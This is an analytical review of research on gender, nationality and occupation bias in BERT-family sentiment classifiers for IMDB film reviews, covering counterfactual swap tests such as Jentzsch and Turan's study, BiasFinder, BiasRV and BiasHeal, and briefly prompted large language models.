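The paper reports 63 classifiers, but there were only 49. Each pretrained model yielded seven classifiers, one trained on the unchanged reviews, three on stripped reviews (one per word list) and three on balanced reviews. Jentzsch and Turan's published code, *bias-bert*, describes the same seven training specifications, each of which produces one model. They got 63 results by testing each classifier trained on unchanged reviews with all three lists. Those three results are not independent, which matters because the three largest signed shifts in the study all come from one such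 classifier, ALBERT large.

### Significance and size

Jentzsch and Turan calculated a signed and an absolute shift for each result, with positive differences favouring the male version. To decide whether a classifier was biased, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Discard the reviews whose two scores are equal.
2. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring direction, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
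3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour the male version, and separately those that favour the female version.
4. Compare the two sums. If gender makes no difference, they should be about equal.

For example, differences of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.02 have ranks 3, 1 and 2, so the male sum is 5 and the female sum is 1.

Of the 63 results, 57 were significant at the 0.1% level, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female versions. The paper lists only five of the six exceptions. The sixth is the result for BERT large trained on pronoun-balanced reviews, which was significant at the 5% level but not at the 0.1% level.

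These results are weaker than they sound, because a test on more than 16,000 pairs can detect an extremely small imbalance. If the male side had 52% of the rank total instead of 50%, the result would be highly significant even after correcting for 63 tests. The 57 include RoBERTa base trained on pronoun-balanced reviews, which favoured the female versions by an average of only 0.02 percentage points. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that the large sample probably contributed to the significance levels and that these needn't correspond to effect size.

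In the paper's main table, which leaves out reviews whose score did not change, the average absolute shifts ranged from 0.16 to 1.72 percentage points (0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1 is one point). The largest average signed shift was 1.37 points in favour of men, for an ALBERT large classifier, and no other classifier's signed shift exceeded 0.5 points. Over all 25,000 reviews, the absolute shifts ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 points, and the largest signed shift was 1.1 points.

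The count of 41 to 16 is based on the average score difference, which can favour one gender even when more reviews favour the other. When ALBERT base, trained on unchanged reviews, was tested with the full list, 11,645 reviews scored higher in the male version and 9,112 in the female version. The average still favoured the female versions by 0.23 points, because the differences in their favour were larger. The same mismatch occurs in five of the 16 results counted as favouring women. In 47 of the 58 significant results, more reviews scored higher in the male version than in the female version.

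### How many labels could flip

Jentzsch and Turan did not report how many reviews changed label, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and shifted equally across the scale, the share of reviews that changed label would equal the absolute shift in score. That would be between 25 and 360 of the 25,000 reviews, depending on the classifier.

Fine-tuned classifiers tend to give few scores near 0.5, so there should be fewer flips than these assumptions imply. But scores near 0.5 also move more easily than scores near 0 or 1, which raises the number. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

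RoBERTa large, trained on unchanged reviews and tested with the full list, is a more typical classifier than ALBERT large. Its absolute shift over all reviews was 0.36 points, and its signed shift was 0.19 points in favour of men. On the same assumptions, if the cast of a film with 1,000 reviews changed from all male to all female, about four labels would flip, for a net loss of about two positive labels, compared with about eleven with ALBERT large.

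The classifiers' ordinary mistakes were far more numerous. The paper gives their accuracy as 77% to 84%, but its appendix lists five ALBERT classifiers below that range, the worst at 69.3%. Each classifier therefore got between about 4,100 and 7,700 of the 25,000 labels wrong. Even the best fell short of the 88.89% that Maas and colleagues reached in 2011, and was much less accurate than the fine-tuned models in *BiasFinder*. Removing punctuation and capitals may have lowered accuracy, particularly for RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital from lower-case letters.

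The low accuracy also makes the shifts harder to generalise. Across the 63 results, less accurate classifiers tended to have larger absolute shifts, with a correlation of −0.48. A well-trained classifier might have smaller shifts than most classifiers in the study.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

A classifier could learn to associate gender words with sentiment in pretraining, from books and Wikipedia, or in fine-tuning, from the movie reviews. The stage at which this happens determines whether the problem can be fixed by the few organisations that train the underlying models or by everyone who builds a classifier from one.

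Jentzsch and Turan reasoned that if the association came from the reviews, stripping or balancing the gender words in the training data should remove it. They saw no considerable effect and concluded that the bias most likely came from pretraining. Their 63 results look more mixed when grouped by training data. The two averages are in percentage points and leave out reviews whose score did not change.

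| Training reviews | Male version higher | Female version higher | No significant difference | Average size of signed shift | Average absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Stripped | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

ALBERT large accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. Without it, the average signed shifts are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.11 points, and the absolute shifts are nearly identical at 0.46, 0.46 and 0.45.

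So the researchers are right about the absolute shift, which the training data barely affected. But balancing reduced the signed shift in 15 of 21 comparisons with unchanged reviews, and the preference for male versions almost disappeared. All five results without a significant difference come from balanced training. After balanced training, swapping the gender words still changed the scores, but about as often in one direction as in the other.

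The effect of balanced training doesn't prove that the preference came from the reviews. Balanced training presents every review in both versions with the same label, which teaches a classifier to disregard gender words wherever it learned to respond to them. Training on the stripped reviews is a better test of where the preference came from. A classifier fine-tuned without the word "she" cannot have learned during fine-tuning that "she" is a bad sign. The classifiers trained on stripped reviews still mostly favoured the male versions, which is reasonable evidence that pretraining alone can produce a shift.

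The stripped reviews still contained other clues to gender. Deleting the pronouns left "actress" and "mother", and deleting all the words on the full list left the names. A classifier could learn a slight association between women and negative reviews from "Meg Ryan" and "Jennifer", then apply it to "she" because it learned during pretraining that these words are related.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) also trained RoBERTa's architecture without pretraining, a comparison missing from the IMDB experiment. One of their tasks was to identify people's occupations from online biographies, where classifiers recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. The gender gaps across occupations were nearly the same with and without pretraining (a correlation of 0.93). In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in these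 gaps. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the gaps in the pretrained model. Jentzsch and Turan blamed pretraining because rebalancing the training data had weak effects, but here rebalancing had weak effects in a task where the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias.

Their second task, detecting toxic comments, shows how a model can learn the same association from either pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" or "Jewish" from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's pattern of errors across the terms barely changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), but without pretraining, the pattern disappeared (0.09). A small number of comments containing a term was enough to bring back the bias in the model without pretraining. Removing the association from only one stage therefore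 did little.

Steed and colleagues compared error rates on different people's texts, while Jentzsch and Turan measured score changes on the same text, so the results of one study don't transfer directly to the other. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also attributes most of the bias in similar tasks to fine-tuning data. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports a different result for models that users adapt by prompting rather than fine-tuning.

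Jentzsch and Turan suggested repeating their experiment with debiased pretrained models. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) reports an experiment close to this one. The researchers had 524 crowdworkers rewrite text to refer to people of a different gender, race or age, and trained a model on the resulting 98,583 examples to do the same automatically. They used this model to rewrite RoBERTa's pretraining text, and pretrained a new version, FairBERTa, on the result. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and FairBERTa on original or rewritten task data and counted how many labels changed when the test texts were rewritten. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) and deciding whether two questions are duplicates.

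| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | Flip rate, film-review sentences | Flip rate, question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.55% | 7.60% |
| Rewritten | Original | 1.02% | 5.56% |
| Original | Rewritten | 1.02% | 3.22% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 0.51% | 2.86% |

The film-review column is weak evidence that both stages matter equally, because it involves very few sentences. All the study's film-review percentages are multiples of 0.51%, which implies a test set of about 196 sentences, so the four rates correspond to five, two, two and one flips. With a smaller pretraining corpus, fine-tuning RoBERTa on rewritten reviews raised the rate from 1.02% to 3.06%, or from two flips to six. Differences this small could be due to chance.

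The question pairs are more informative because they showed the same pattern for both corpus sizes. For the larger corpus, rewriting the pretraining text reduced flips by about a quarter, and rewriting the fine-tuning text reduced them by more than half. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) also found that balanced fine-tuning had large effects in toxicity detection, reducing the signed shift between Black and white versions of a comment from 0.024–0.032 to 0.002–0.006.

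*Rewriting History* (2025) provides further direct evidence about pretraining. It swapped the pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and models of two sizes then showed less gender bias about professions. The test did not involve sentiment.

These studies suggest that pretraining alone can cause a shift, but that fine-tuning data also has a considerable influence. Developers of movie-review classifiers can probably remove much of a consistent gender preference by balancing the training reviews, but random shifts in both directions are harder to remove.

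### Model size and architecture

Jentzsch and Turan also attribute the bias to pretraining because it differed between pretrained models. They report that DistilBERT's biases were about half as big as those of BERT and RoBERTa, and ALBERT's about twice as big. They also report that larger models within each family were more biased. The next table averages the nine absolute shifts and seven accuracies they published for each model.

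| Pretrained model | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy | Average absolute shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| BERT base | 110 | 82.7% | 0.40 |
| BERT large | 340 | 79.5% | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 | 82.4% | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 | 81.8% | 0.34 |
| ALBERT base | 11 | 76.2% | 0.74 |
| ALBERT large | 17 | 77.4% | 0.95 |

The figures confirm the claim about ALBERT but not the one about DistilBERT, whose average was only slightly below BERT base's and was above RoBERTa base's.

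Within each family, the larger model had the larger average shift. BERT's large version had a larger shift than its base version in all nine results. The pattern was weaker for ALBERT, where the base version had the larger shift in three of nine. For RoBERTa, the average difference was only 0.06 points, which does not fit the paper's description of "much bigger" biases. Across families, larger models did not consistently have larger shifts. The model with the fewest parameters had the second-largest shift, and the model with the most had one of the smallest.

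Accuracy predicts the shifts better than model size does. The four models with an average accuracy above 81% had absolute shifts of 0.28 to 0.40 points, while the three below 80% had shifts of 0.63 to 0.95. BERT large was less accurate than BERT base and more sensitive to gender words. Large models can be hard to fine-tune, and a poorly trained classifier may respond more to all kinds of irrelevant changes. In the RoBERTa family, where accuracy was nearly equal, size made little difference.

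Differences in training text also complicate the comparison between architectures. Jentzsch and Turan state that all seven models learned from similar text, a collection of books and English Wikipedia. But according to the researchers who built FairBERTa, books and Wikipedia made up only 16 of the 160 gigabytes in RoBERTa's full pretraining corpus. Any difference between RoBERTa and the other models could therefore be due to the text as much as to the architecture.

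Chance also affects every comparison, because each pretrained model is the product of one pretraining run. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes copies of BERT that differ only in the random choices made during training. Of five copies examined closely, one had clearly different gender bias from the rest on a test of whom a pronoun refers to. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs. Fine-tuning adds more variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, found moderate differences between models fine-tuned on identical data with different random seeds. Averaging over three seeds gave more stable results. Jentzsch and Turan retrained their classifiers with different batch sizes for 21 conditions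 and saw no effect on bias, but they did not report repeated runs with different seeds.

### What else the swap changes

The absolute shift grew with the length of the word list, from an average of 0.32 points with the pronouns to 0.57 with the short list and 0.69 with the full list. Jentzsch and Turan take this as a sign that most of the added words carry bias. But a longer list also changes more text, and classifiers can respond to changes that have nothing to do with gender. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports that randomly deleting or reordering words also changed a sentiment classifier's results. The IMDB experiment has no comparison that changes the same number of non-gendered words, so the share of the absolute shift due to gender is unknown.

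Several words on the full list, including "count", "host", "giant", "master", "beard" and "god", often have nothing to do with gender. If the female version replaces every "count" with "countess", "lost count of the clichés" becomes "lost countess of the clichés". A lower score for the altered sentence would not be evidence of bias against women.

Even the pronoun list, which looks the safest, creates odd sentences. It changes "he" but not "father", so the female version can describe a father as "she". It also lacks "himself", so it produces phrases such as "she blames himself". English uses "her" for both "him" and "his", so a fixed list can only replace "her" with the same word every time, even where the other is correct. One automatic tool that the FairBERTa researchers tested turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek".

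The unchanged names may be the most serious difficulty, because they could account for the direction of the shift. A review of a Tom Cruise film will say "he" and "Tom Cruise" in the male version but "she" and "Tom Cruise" in the female version. For a Meryl Streep film, the male version has the mismatch. These effects would cancel out if reviews mentioned men and women equally. However, *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* selected 9,790 IMDB reviews that could be classified as being about men or about women, and 72% were about men. In most reviews, then, the female version is further from what the reviewer wrote and contains more mismatches. Barriere and Cifuentes suspected that unnatural text pushes a classifier towards negative predictions. If that happens here, classifiers would rate the male versions more positively even if they had not learned to associate women with negative sentiment.

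This explanation also fits the results of balanced training, where classifiers learned from thousands of mismatched reviews and largely stopped scoring the male versions higher. Separating the reviews originally about men from those originally about women would test the explanation. Gender is the likely cause if the male version scores higher in both groups, while editing is the likely cause if the version closer to the original does. Jentzsch and Turan did not publish this breakdown, but anyone could produce it with their code and the public reviews.

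### Later gender swaps on film reviews

No direct replication of the IMDB experiment appears to exist. The nearest later study is *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, which uses sentiment analysis to demonstrate its recommendations. The study added gender-swapped copies to its 9,790 IMDB reviews, fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on the combined set, and tested them on 462 gender-swapped film-review sentences from SST. The magnitude of the signed shift was 0.5 percentage points for ALBERT, 0.05 for BERT and 0.9 for RoBERTa.

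These shifts are of the same order as those on whole reviews, even though the test sentences were much shorter. The models rank differently, however. RoBERTa had the smallest absolute shifts in Jentzsch and Turan's study but the largest signed shift here. The researchers chose BERT as the fairest of the three, but they trained each model only once and used 462 sentences, so the ranking could change if someone repeated the test. They also didn't report shifts for classifiers trained on the unbalanced reviews, so we can't tell from their figures whether balancing helped.

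Individual sentences can shift much more than these averages. *Double Perturbation* (2021) includes a sentence about a "hamfisted romantic comedy" that a classifier rated 55% likely to be positive with the word "boy" and 67% likely with "girl". Changing words unrelated to gender also changed this 12-point gap, which grew to 14 points when "across" became "from" and shrank to 6 when "of" became "gives".

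Swapping methods have improved since 2022. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the neighbouring words to choose between "him" and "his" when replacing "her", and leaves quotations and fixed phrases unchanged. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes a computational method for swapping only the gendered words in classic novels. Rerunning the IMDB experiment with such methods, and with names that match the pronouns, would remove many of the faulty pairs.

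## Swapping names, nationalities and occupations in IMDB reviews automatically

Jentzsch and Turan's gender swap left names unchanged, so a review could call Tom Cruise "she". The year before, software engineers at Singapore Management University had released BiasFinder, a tool that works out which words in a review refer to the same person and changes them together. It can also change a person's apparent country of origin or occupation, and it writes dozens of versions of each review instead of two. Asyrofi and colleagues used it to find 782,581 label flips in five classifiers fine-tuned on IMDB. These flips were well under 1% of the pairs tested, and many probably had little to do with demographic groups.

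### Label flips as software faults

BiasFinder relies on metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the correct output for every input. Instead, they check a rule that connects several outputs. *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the values differ, the program has a fault, although the test doesn't show which value is wrong.

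The test requires a sentiment classifier to give both versions in a counterfactual pair the same label, so every label flip counts as a fault. The tester needs neither labelled reviews nor access to the classifier's internals, so the method also works on commercial services. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) presents such automated tools as an answer to the complaint that hand-written templates are too simple. Later tools, such as *GenFair* (2025), apply the same method to large language models. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites several more, including a test for combined biases in LLaMA and GPT.

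### MT-NLP

Ma, Wang and Liu built an earlier tool, MT-NLP, which changes one word at a time. It looks up each noun in ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts, to see whether the noun means a person. It then alters the noun in one of two ways:

- **Analogy.** MT-NLP represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and looks for the word closest to vector("actor") − vector("male") + vector("female"). The result is "actress".
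- **Insertion.** If the noun is neutral, MT-NLP puts a gendered adjective in front of it, so "Union soldiers" becomes "Union male soldiers".

From 20,000 texts in the IMDB test set, the tool produced 174,183 altered versions, 82% of them by insertion. The researchers ran all the versions through two classifiers they had trained on IMDB, a small neural network and a logistic regression. They also sent about 30,000 versions to each of three commercial services, which limit the length of the text they accept. The label differed from the original's in 0.36% of versions for Microsoft, 0.46% for Google, 0.69% for Amazon, 0.64% for the neural network and 0.76% for the logistic regression.

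Some of these flips are weak evidence of how the classifiers treat gender. The neural network labelled a text positive when it mentioned "Union soldiers" and negative when it mentioned "Union male soldiers". Hardly anyone would write the second phrase, and readers would assume that the soldiers were men in either case. MT-NLP compares each version with the original instead of comparing a male version with a female one, so an awkward extra adjective can cause a flip by itself. Changing a single word also creates contradictions, as when "actor" becomes "actress" but "he" remains in the next sentence.

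### How BiasFinder builds its pairs

BiasFinder avoids most of these contradictions. Asyrofi and colleagues illustrate it with a review of *Never Been Kissed*, which says that Drew Barrymore "is excellent again, she plays her part well". The gender version of the tool works as follows:

1. **Find the person.** A program that recognises names marks "Drew Barrymore" as a person.
2. **Link the references.** A second program groups all the expressions that refer to the same person, in this case "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her".
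3. **Check the review.** BiasFinder continues only if exactly one group refers to a person, and if everything in that group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built on one of 22 gendered nouns, such as "that guy from Blade Runner".
4. **Make a template.** It replaces the references with blanks: "[name] is excellent again, [he/she] plays [his/her] part well".
5. **Fill the blanks.** It inserts 30 male names with male pronouns and 30 female names with female pronouns. All are American first names, to keep nationality out of the comparison.
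6. **Compare the labels.** The classifier labels all 60 versions, and BiasFinder pairs each male version with each female version. That makes 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, and every pair with two different labels counts as a flip.

This design improves on a plain gender swap by replacing a famous actress's name with an unknown "James" or "Anne" in both versions, so neither benefits from what the classifier may have learned about Drew Barrymore's films.

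The check in step 3 makes BiasFinder skip most reviews. Yang, Asyrofi and Lo (2021, *BiasRV*) used the same tool in a later experiment and could generate versions for only 3,042 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews. They write that the rest contain no words to swap, but this can't be the whole reason, since Jentzsch and Turan changed the scores of 65% of the test reviews by swapping pronouns alone. Most of the skipped reviews probably mention several people, so the results describe the minority of reviews that discuss a single person.

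For country of origin, BiasFinder changes only the name. In a review that calls Lauren Holly "wonderful" and "funny", the pronouns show that she is a woman, so BiasFinder replaces her name with female names from different countries. It has only one male and one female name for each of 26 countries, so nobody can tell whether a classifier reacts to Somali names in general or just to "Waabberi". Barriere and Cifuentes avoided this problem by using many names per country.

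The occupation version replaces the first occupation it finds with each of 79 lawful, gender-neutral ones. In a review that praises Jennifer Jones's performance as a doctor, "a doctor" becomes "a teacher" or "an engineer". The tool deletes any description in front of the occupation so that "race car driver" doesn't become "race car secretary".

### Flips by model

Asyrofi and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA (another relative of BERT) and Muppet, a RoBERTa model with extra training on many labelled tasks. They published the number of flips but not the flip rates, so the percentages in this table are rough estimates calculated from those counts, as explained below the table.

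| Model | IMDB accuracy | Gender flips | Country flips | Occupation flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.12% | 7,723 (0.34%) | 4,794 (0.28%) | 200,400 (0.23%) |
| RoBERTa | 92.84% | 8,051 (0.35%) | 2,620 (0.15%) | 134,926 (0.15%) |
| ALBERT | 89.45% | 14,966 (0.65%) | 3,566 (0.21%) | 184,496 (0.21%) |
| Muppet | 95.29% | 5,747 (0.25%) | 2,832 (0.17%) | 85,256 (0.10%) |
| ELECTRA | 91.20% | 5,862 (0.26%) | 3,004 (0.18%) | 118,338 (0.13%) |
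| All five | – | 42,349 (0.37%) | 16,816 (0.20%) | 723,416 (0.16%) |

For gender, BiasFinder made 153,866 versions from 3,015 templates, or about 51 per template. The average is below 60 because a review with pronouns but no name gets only one version per gender. If every template has either 60 versions or two, then about 2,549 have 60 and 466 have two. That gives 2,549 × 900 + 466, or about 2.29 million pairs. BERT's 7,723 flips are 0.34% of these pairs. If all 3,015 templates had 900 pairs, the rate would be 0.28%. The estimate ignores templates with gendered nouns, which can have other numbers of versions.

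Each of the 2,828 country templates has 25 versions, one fewer than the number of countries the paper gives. Those 25 versions form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 different pairs, which makes 848,400 pairs across all the country templates. Each of the 14,319 occupation templates has 79 versions, which form 3,081 pairs, for a total of about 44.1 million.

BiasFinder also seems to have counted each country and occupation pair twice, once in each order. The paper gives 20 counts for these two attributes, ten for IMDB and ten for a collection of tweets, and all 20 are even. That would happen by chance about once in a million times. Several of the gender counts are odd, as expected, because a male-female pair comes up only once. The table's percentages for country and occupation assume double counting and would be twice as high if each pair had been counted once.

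Occupation has 17 times as many flips as gender but a lower flip rate. It has more flips because film reviews often mention directors, writers and actors, which yields more templates, and because 79 occupations form far more pairs. Ranking the models by occupation flips also almost exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. This fits Jentzsch and Turan's results, where less accurate classifiers reacted more strongly to gender words, and suggests that flips partly measure how unstable a classifier is in general.

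### Which tool finds the most bias

Asyrofi and colleagues conclude that BiasFinder is better at exposing gender bias than MT-NLP and the Equity Evaluation Corpus because it finds more flips. The comparison changes when the flips are divided by the number of pairs. The Equity Evaluation Corpus contributed 140 templates, one for each combination of an emotional sentence and an emotion word. Each template takes 30 male and 30 female expressions, which gives 900 pairs per template and 126,000 in total. The estimate of the number of pairs for MT-NLP assumes one comparison per altered version.

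| Source of test texts | Versions | Average flips per model | Estimated pairs | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder | 153,866 | 8,470 | 2.29 million | 0.37% |
| MT-NLP | 285,976 | 906 | 286,000 | 0.32% |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 4,588 | 126,000 | 3.6% |

BiasFinder found nine times as many flips as MT-NLP, but at about the same rate. The short sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus flipped ten times as often as the reviews. The difference was even larger for BERT, which flipped on 5,674 pairs (4.5%) in the corpus, compared with 0.34% of pairs in the reviews.

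The likely reason is that the sentences are short, and BiasFinder's results on tweets also suggest this. After fine-tuning on tweets, the five models averaged 24,883 gender flips, or about 2.7% of the pairs by the same method. The tweet classifiers were less accurate, at 83% to 86%, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The models also rank differently on the two kinds of text. Of the five, ALBERT had the most gender flips on reviews but the fewest on the short sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. A developer who used that corpus to choose the fairest model would have picked the least fair one for film reviews, as measured by gender flips.

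Even a flip rate doesn't show how many reviews are affected. A single review can contribute 900 flips if all its male versions get one label and all its female versions get the other, so BERT's 7,723 flips could come from as few as nine reviews. At the other extreme, a review in which only one of the 60 names gets a different label contributes 30 flips, one for each name of the other gender. It would take about 257 such reviews to produce the same total.

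### Reading the published flips

Asyrofi and colleagues give an example of a gender flip. The review complains that the film "had a lot of problems", calls it "a piece of crap", and says that the main character isn't worth the trouble, but it ends with "My score: 10". One version names the character Benedetto and the other Elaisha. Even a human reader would struggle to tell what the reviewer thought, so a classifier could easily score the review near 0.5, where a tiny change decides the label. BiasFinder is also supposed to insert the most common American names that belong to only one gender worldwide, but neither Benedetto nor Elaisha is common in the United States. The flip could be due to gender, or to one of the names appearing less often in the model's training data.

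The country example has the same weakness. It is a favourable text about a jazz musician in Germany, called Waabberi in one version and Keyghobad, a name from Iran, in the other. Any two rare names might have caused the prediction to flip.

An unclear opinion does not explain the occupation example as well. The review praises a "great underrated movie" with "good actors and a wonderful story line", yet its label changed when "housekeeper" became "programmer". But the sentence containing the swapped word was already ungrammatical, and in one version it reads "the housekeeper the bad guy is wonderful".

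Swapping occupations often breaks the text. In one review, Boris Leskin plays a grandfather who is also "driver of the tour car", which BiasFinder changes to "secretary of the tour car". To find out how often this happens, Asyrofi and colleagues asked two native English speakers to rate the fluency of 384 random versions of each type. A score of 1 meant that the changed part looked absurd or inconsistent, and a score of 3 meant that everything looked natural.

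| Versions | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (BiasFinder) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gender (BiasFinder) | 2.32 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Gender (MT-NLP) | 1.78 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| Occupation (BiasFinder) | 1.46 | 2.08 | 1.77 |

The occupation versions were rated 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 3, which is below the midpoint of 2. The researchers consider this passable because they put the midpoint at 1.5. Country versions got a perfect rating because only a name changes, and any name is grammatical. The ratings cover random versions, not the ones that flipped. If broken text causes flips, the flipped pairs would have lower ratings than these averages.

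An earlier version of the paper, which tested only a BERT classifier, did have two annotators judge whether both texts in flipped pairs were coherent and should have the same sentiment. They accepted 76.3% and 58.8% of the gender flips, 65.0% and 78.0% of the occupation flips, and 95.8% and 65.0% of the country flips. So even with careful linking of references, at least one annotator rejected more than a third of the flips for each attribute. One rejected pair changed "the director failed to focus on character development" to "the banker failed to focus on character development".

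### Separating a gender pattern from an unstable label

Suppose a classifier labels 21 of a review's 30 male versions positive, and also 21 of its 30 female versions. It treats the two genders alike, but each of the 21 positive male versions forms a flip with each of the nine negative female versions, and each of the nine negative male versions forms a flip with each of the 21 positive female versions. The review therefore produces 21 × 9 + 9 × 21 = 378 flips. Across many reviews, a classifier whose labels change with the name can produce thousands of flips without favouring either gender.

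BiasRV, a second tool by some of the same researchers, corrects for this. It compares the share of positive labels among the male versions with that among the female versions, and reports a review only if the shares differ by more than ten percentage points. In the example above, both shares are 70%, so BiasRV does not report the review. Yang and colleagues applied it to a BERT classifier with 92.0% accuracy and found 15 biased predictions (0.5%) among the 3,042 reviews that could be tested.

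Some of those 15 alarms could still be due to chance. Suppose a review is so close to the threshold that each of its 60 versions has an even chance of a positive label, whatever the gender. The two groups' counts of positive labels would then differ by at least four, enough for an alarm, about 37% of the time. On this extreme assumption, 41 such reviews among the 3,042 could produce 15 alarms without any gender bias.

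However, chance can't explain the example that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, a favourable review of a horror film that the musician Dee Snider wrote and starred in. When they replaced his name, the classifier labelled the review positive with each of 30 male names and negative with each of 30 female names. The review later uses "he", and they mention only a change of name, so the female versions may have contained a mismatch between name and pronoun. Even if they did not, the shift in score might have been tiny, since scores of 0.51 for the male versions and 0.49 for the female versions would give the same split. A review close to the threshold can still show a consistent gender effect, but the size of that effect can't be determined from the labels alone.

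*BiasHeal* (Yang, Jain and colleagues, 2021) adds some evidence that the shift usually goes in one direction. It found that two BERT classifiers, one trained on IMDB and one on single sentences from film reviews (SST), generally gave higher scores to the male versions. Most of Jentzsch and Turan's results point the same way. The finding also makes it less likely that the higher male scores in their study came only from leftover names, because BiasFinder changes the names along with the pronouns. But *BiasHeal* doesn't give the size of the difference.

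In the same study, the IMDB classifier labelled 93.11% of the 6,387 reviews without an alarm correctly, but only 66.21% of the 145 with one. Yang and colleagues interpret this as poor performance on texts the model is biased towards. An explanation at least as likely is that confusing reviews get scores near 0.5, where the classifier makes more mistakes and any small change can flip the label.

### Averages and majority labels as a repair

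If the label depends on the name, one remedy is to classify many versions of the review with different names and combine the results. This requires no retraining, so a company that buys sentiment analysis from an outside provider can use it.

Ma and colleagues replace a review's score with a weighted average of the scores of the review and its altered versions. A setting called ε limits the difference between the resulting scores of any two versions to a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0 the scores are all equal, and at ε = 0.1 the higher one is at most 10.5% above the lower. With ε at 0.1, more than 98% of the flips disappeared on average. At ε = 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction, and all the flips remained in Amazon's service and in the two classifiers trained on IMDB.

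Google's service behaved differently, with 99.3% of its flips disappearing even at ε = 10. Google labels a text neutral when its score is exactly zero, and most of its flips went from positive or negative to neutral. Moving the score from 0 to 0.001 was enough to restore the old label, so nearly all the "fairness violations" in Google's service came from how it defines neutral.

BiasHeal acts only when BiasRV raises an alarm, and then returns the label that most of the versions received. The final label doesn't depend on the name in the review, because the 60 versions are the same whatever that name is. The researchers hoped that the majority label would also be correct more often, on the theory that a classifier labels most versions correctly and only a few wrongly. They compared it with five alternatives, including the minority label and several averages of the scores.

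| Method | Accuracy on 145 IMDB reviews with an alarm | Accuracy on 35 SST sentences with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.21% | 62.86% |
| Majority label | 68.97% | 54.29% |
| Minority label | 31.03% | 45.71% |
| Average score of all versions | 64.83% | 60.00% |
| Average of the lower-scoring half of the male versions | 57.93% | 60.00% |
| Average of the higher-scoring half of the female versions | 64.83% | 65.71% |
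| Average of the middle half of all scores | 64.14% | 60.00% |

On IMDB, the majority label raised the number of correct predictions from 96 to 100, an improvement of 0.06 percentage points across all 6,532 reviews evaluated. On the SST sentences, it lowered the number from 22 to 19. The best method on SST, the average over the higher-scoring female versions, classified one more sentence correctly there but two fewer reviews on IMDB. With so few texts, and a different best method on each dataset, the figures don't show that any of the six methods improves accuracy.

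The vote can also tie. If 30 versions of the Dee Snider review were classified as positive and 30 as negative, BiasHeal would label the review positive, as it does with every tie. That label is correct for this review, but a negative review with a tied vote would also be labelled positive.

The check also takes time. A review with a name needs 60 extra classifications, and generating the versions took up to eight seconds for the longest reviews. BiasRV first tries at most four versions of each gender and stops if they all get the same label. This cut the work of analysing the versions by about 74% but missed 6.7% of the biased predictions, or about one review, given how few alarms there were.

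## Large language models prompted to judge sentiment

The classifiers in the BiasFinder tests were all trained on labelled IMDB reviews, but many people now ask a general language model for the sentiment instead. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only published study to have counted how often such a model's label changes after identity swaps in IMDB reviews. Swapping two identity words in a review changed Llama 2's label in 3.52% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 7.12%, compared with flip rates well under 1% in BiasFinder. Both models are now several generations old. Some of HINTER's swaps also changed the reviewer's opinion, and the study did not measure how often the labels would have changed without any swap.

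### The wording of the question

A fine-tuned classifier learns what counts as a positive review from thousands of examples, but a prompted model has to infer it from the instruction, so small differences in wording can change the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it is a sentiment classifier and asks for the sentiment of a paragraph. Souani and colleagues ask the model whether the "emotional tone or attitude" of a review is positive or negative. The two prompts could reasonably get different answers for a review of a harrowing war film that is grim in tone but ends in high praise.

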